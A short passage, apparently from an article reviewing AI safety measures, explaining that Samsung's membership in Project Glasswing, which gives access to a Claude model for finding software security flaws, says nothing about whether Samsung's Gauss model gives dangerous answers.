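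Samsung joined Project Glasswing in June 2026, but its membership does not belong on this list. Through the project, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to one of its Claude models to find security flaws in software. Samsung may use the model to make its phones safer, and may even find bugs in the programs that run Gauss, but that would not show whether Gauss gives dangerous answers.
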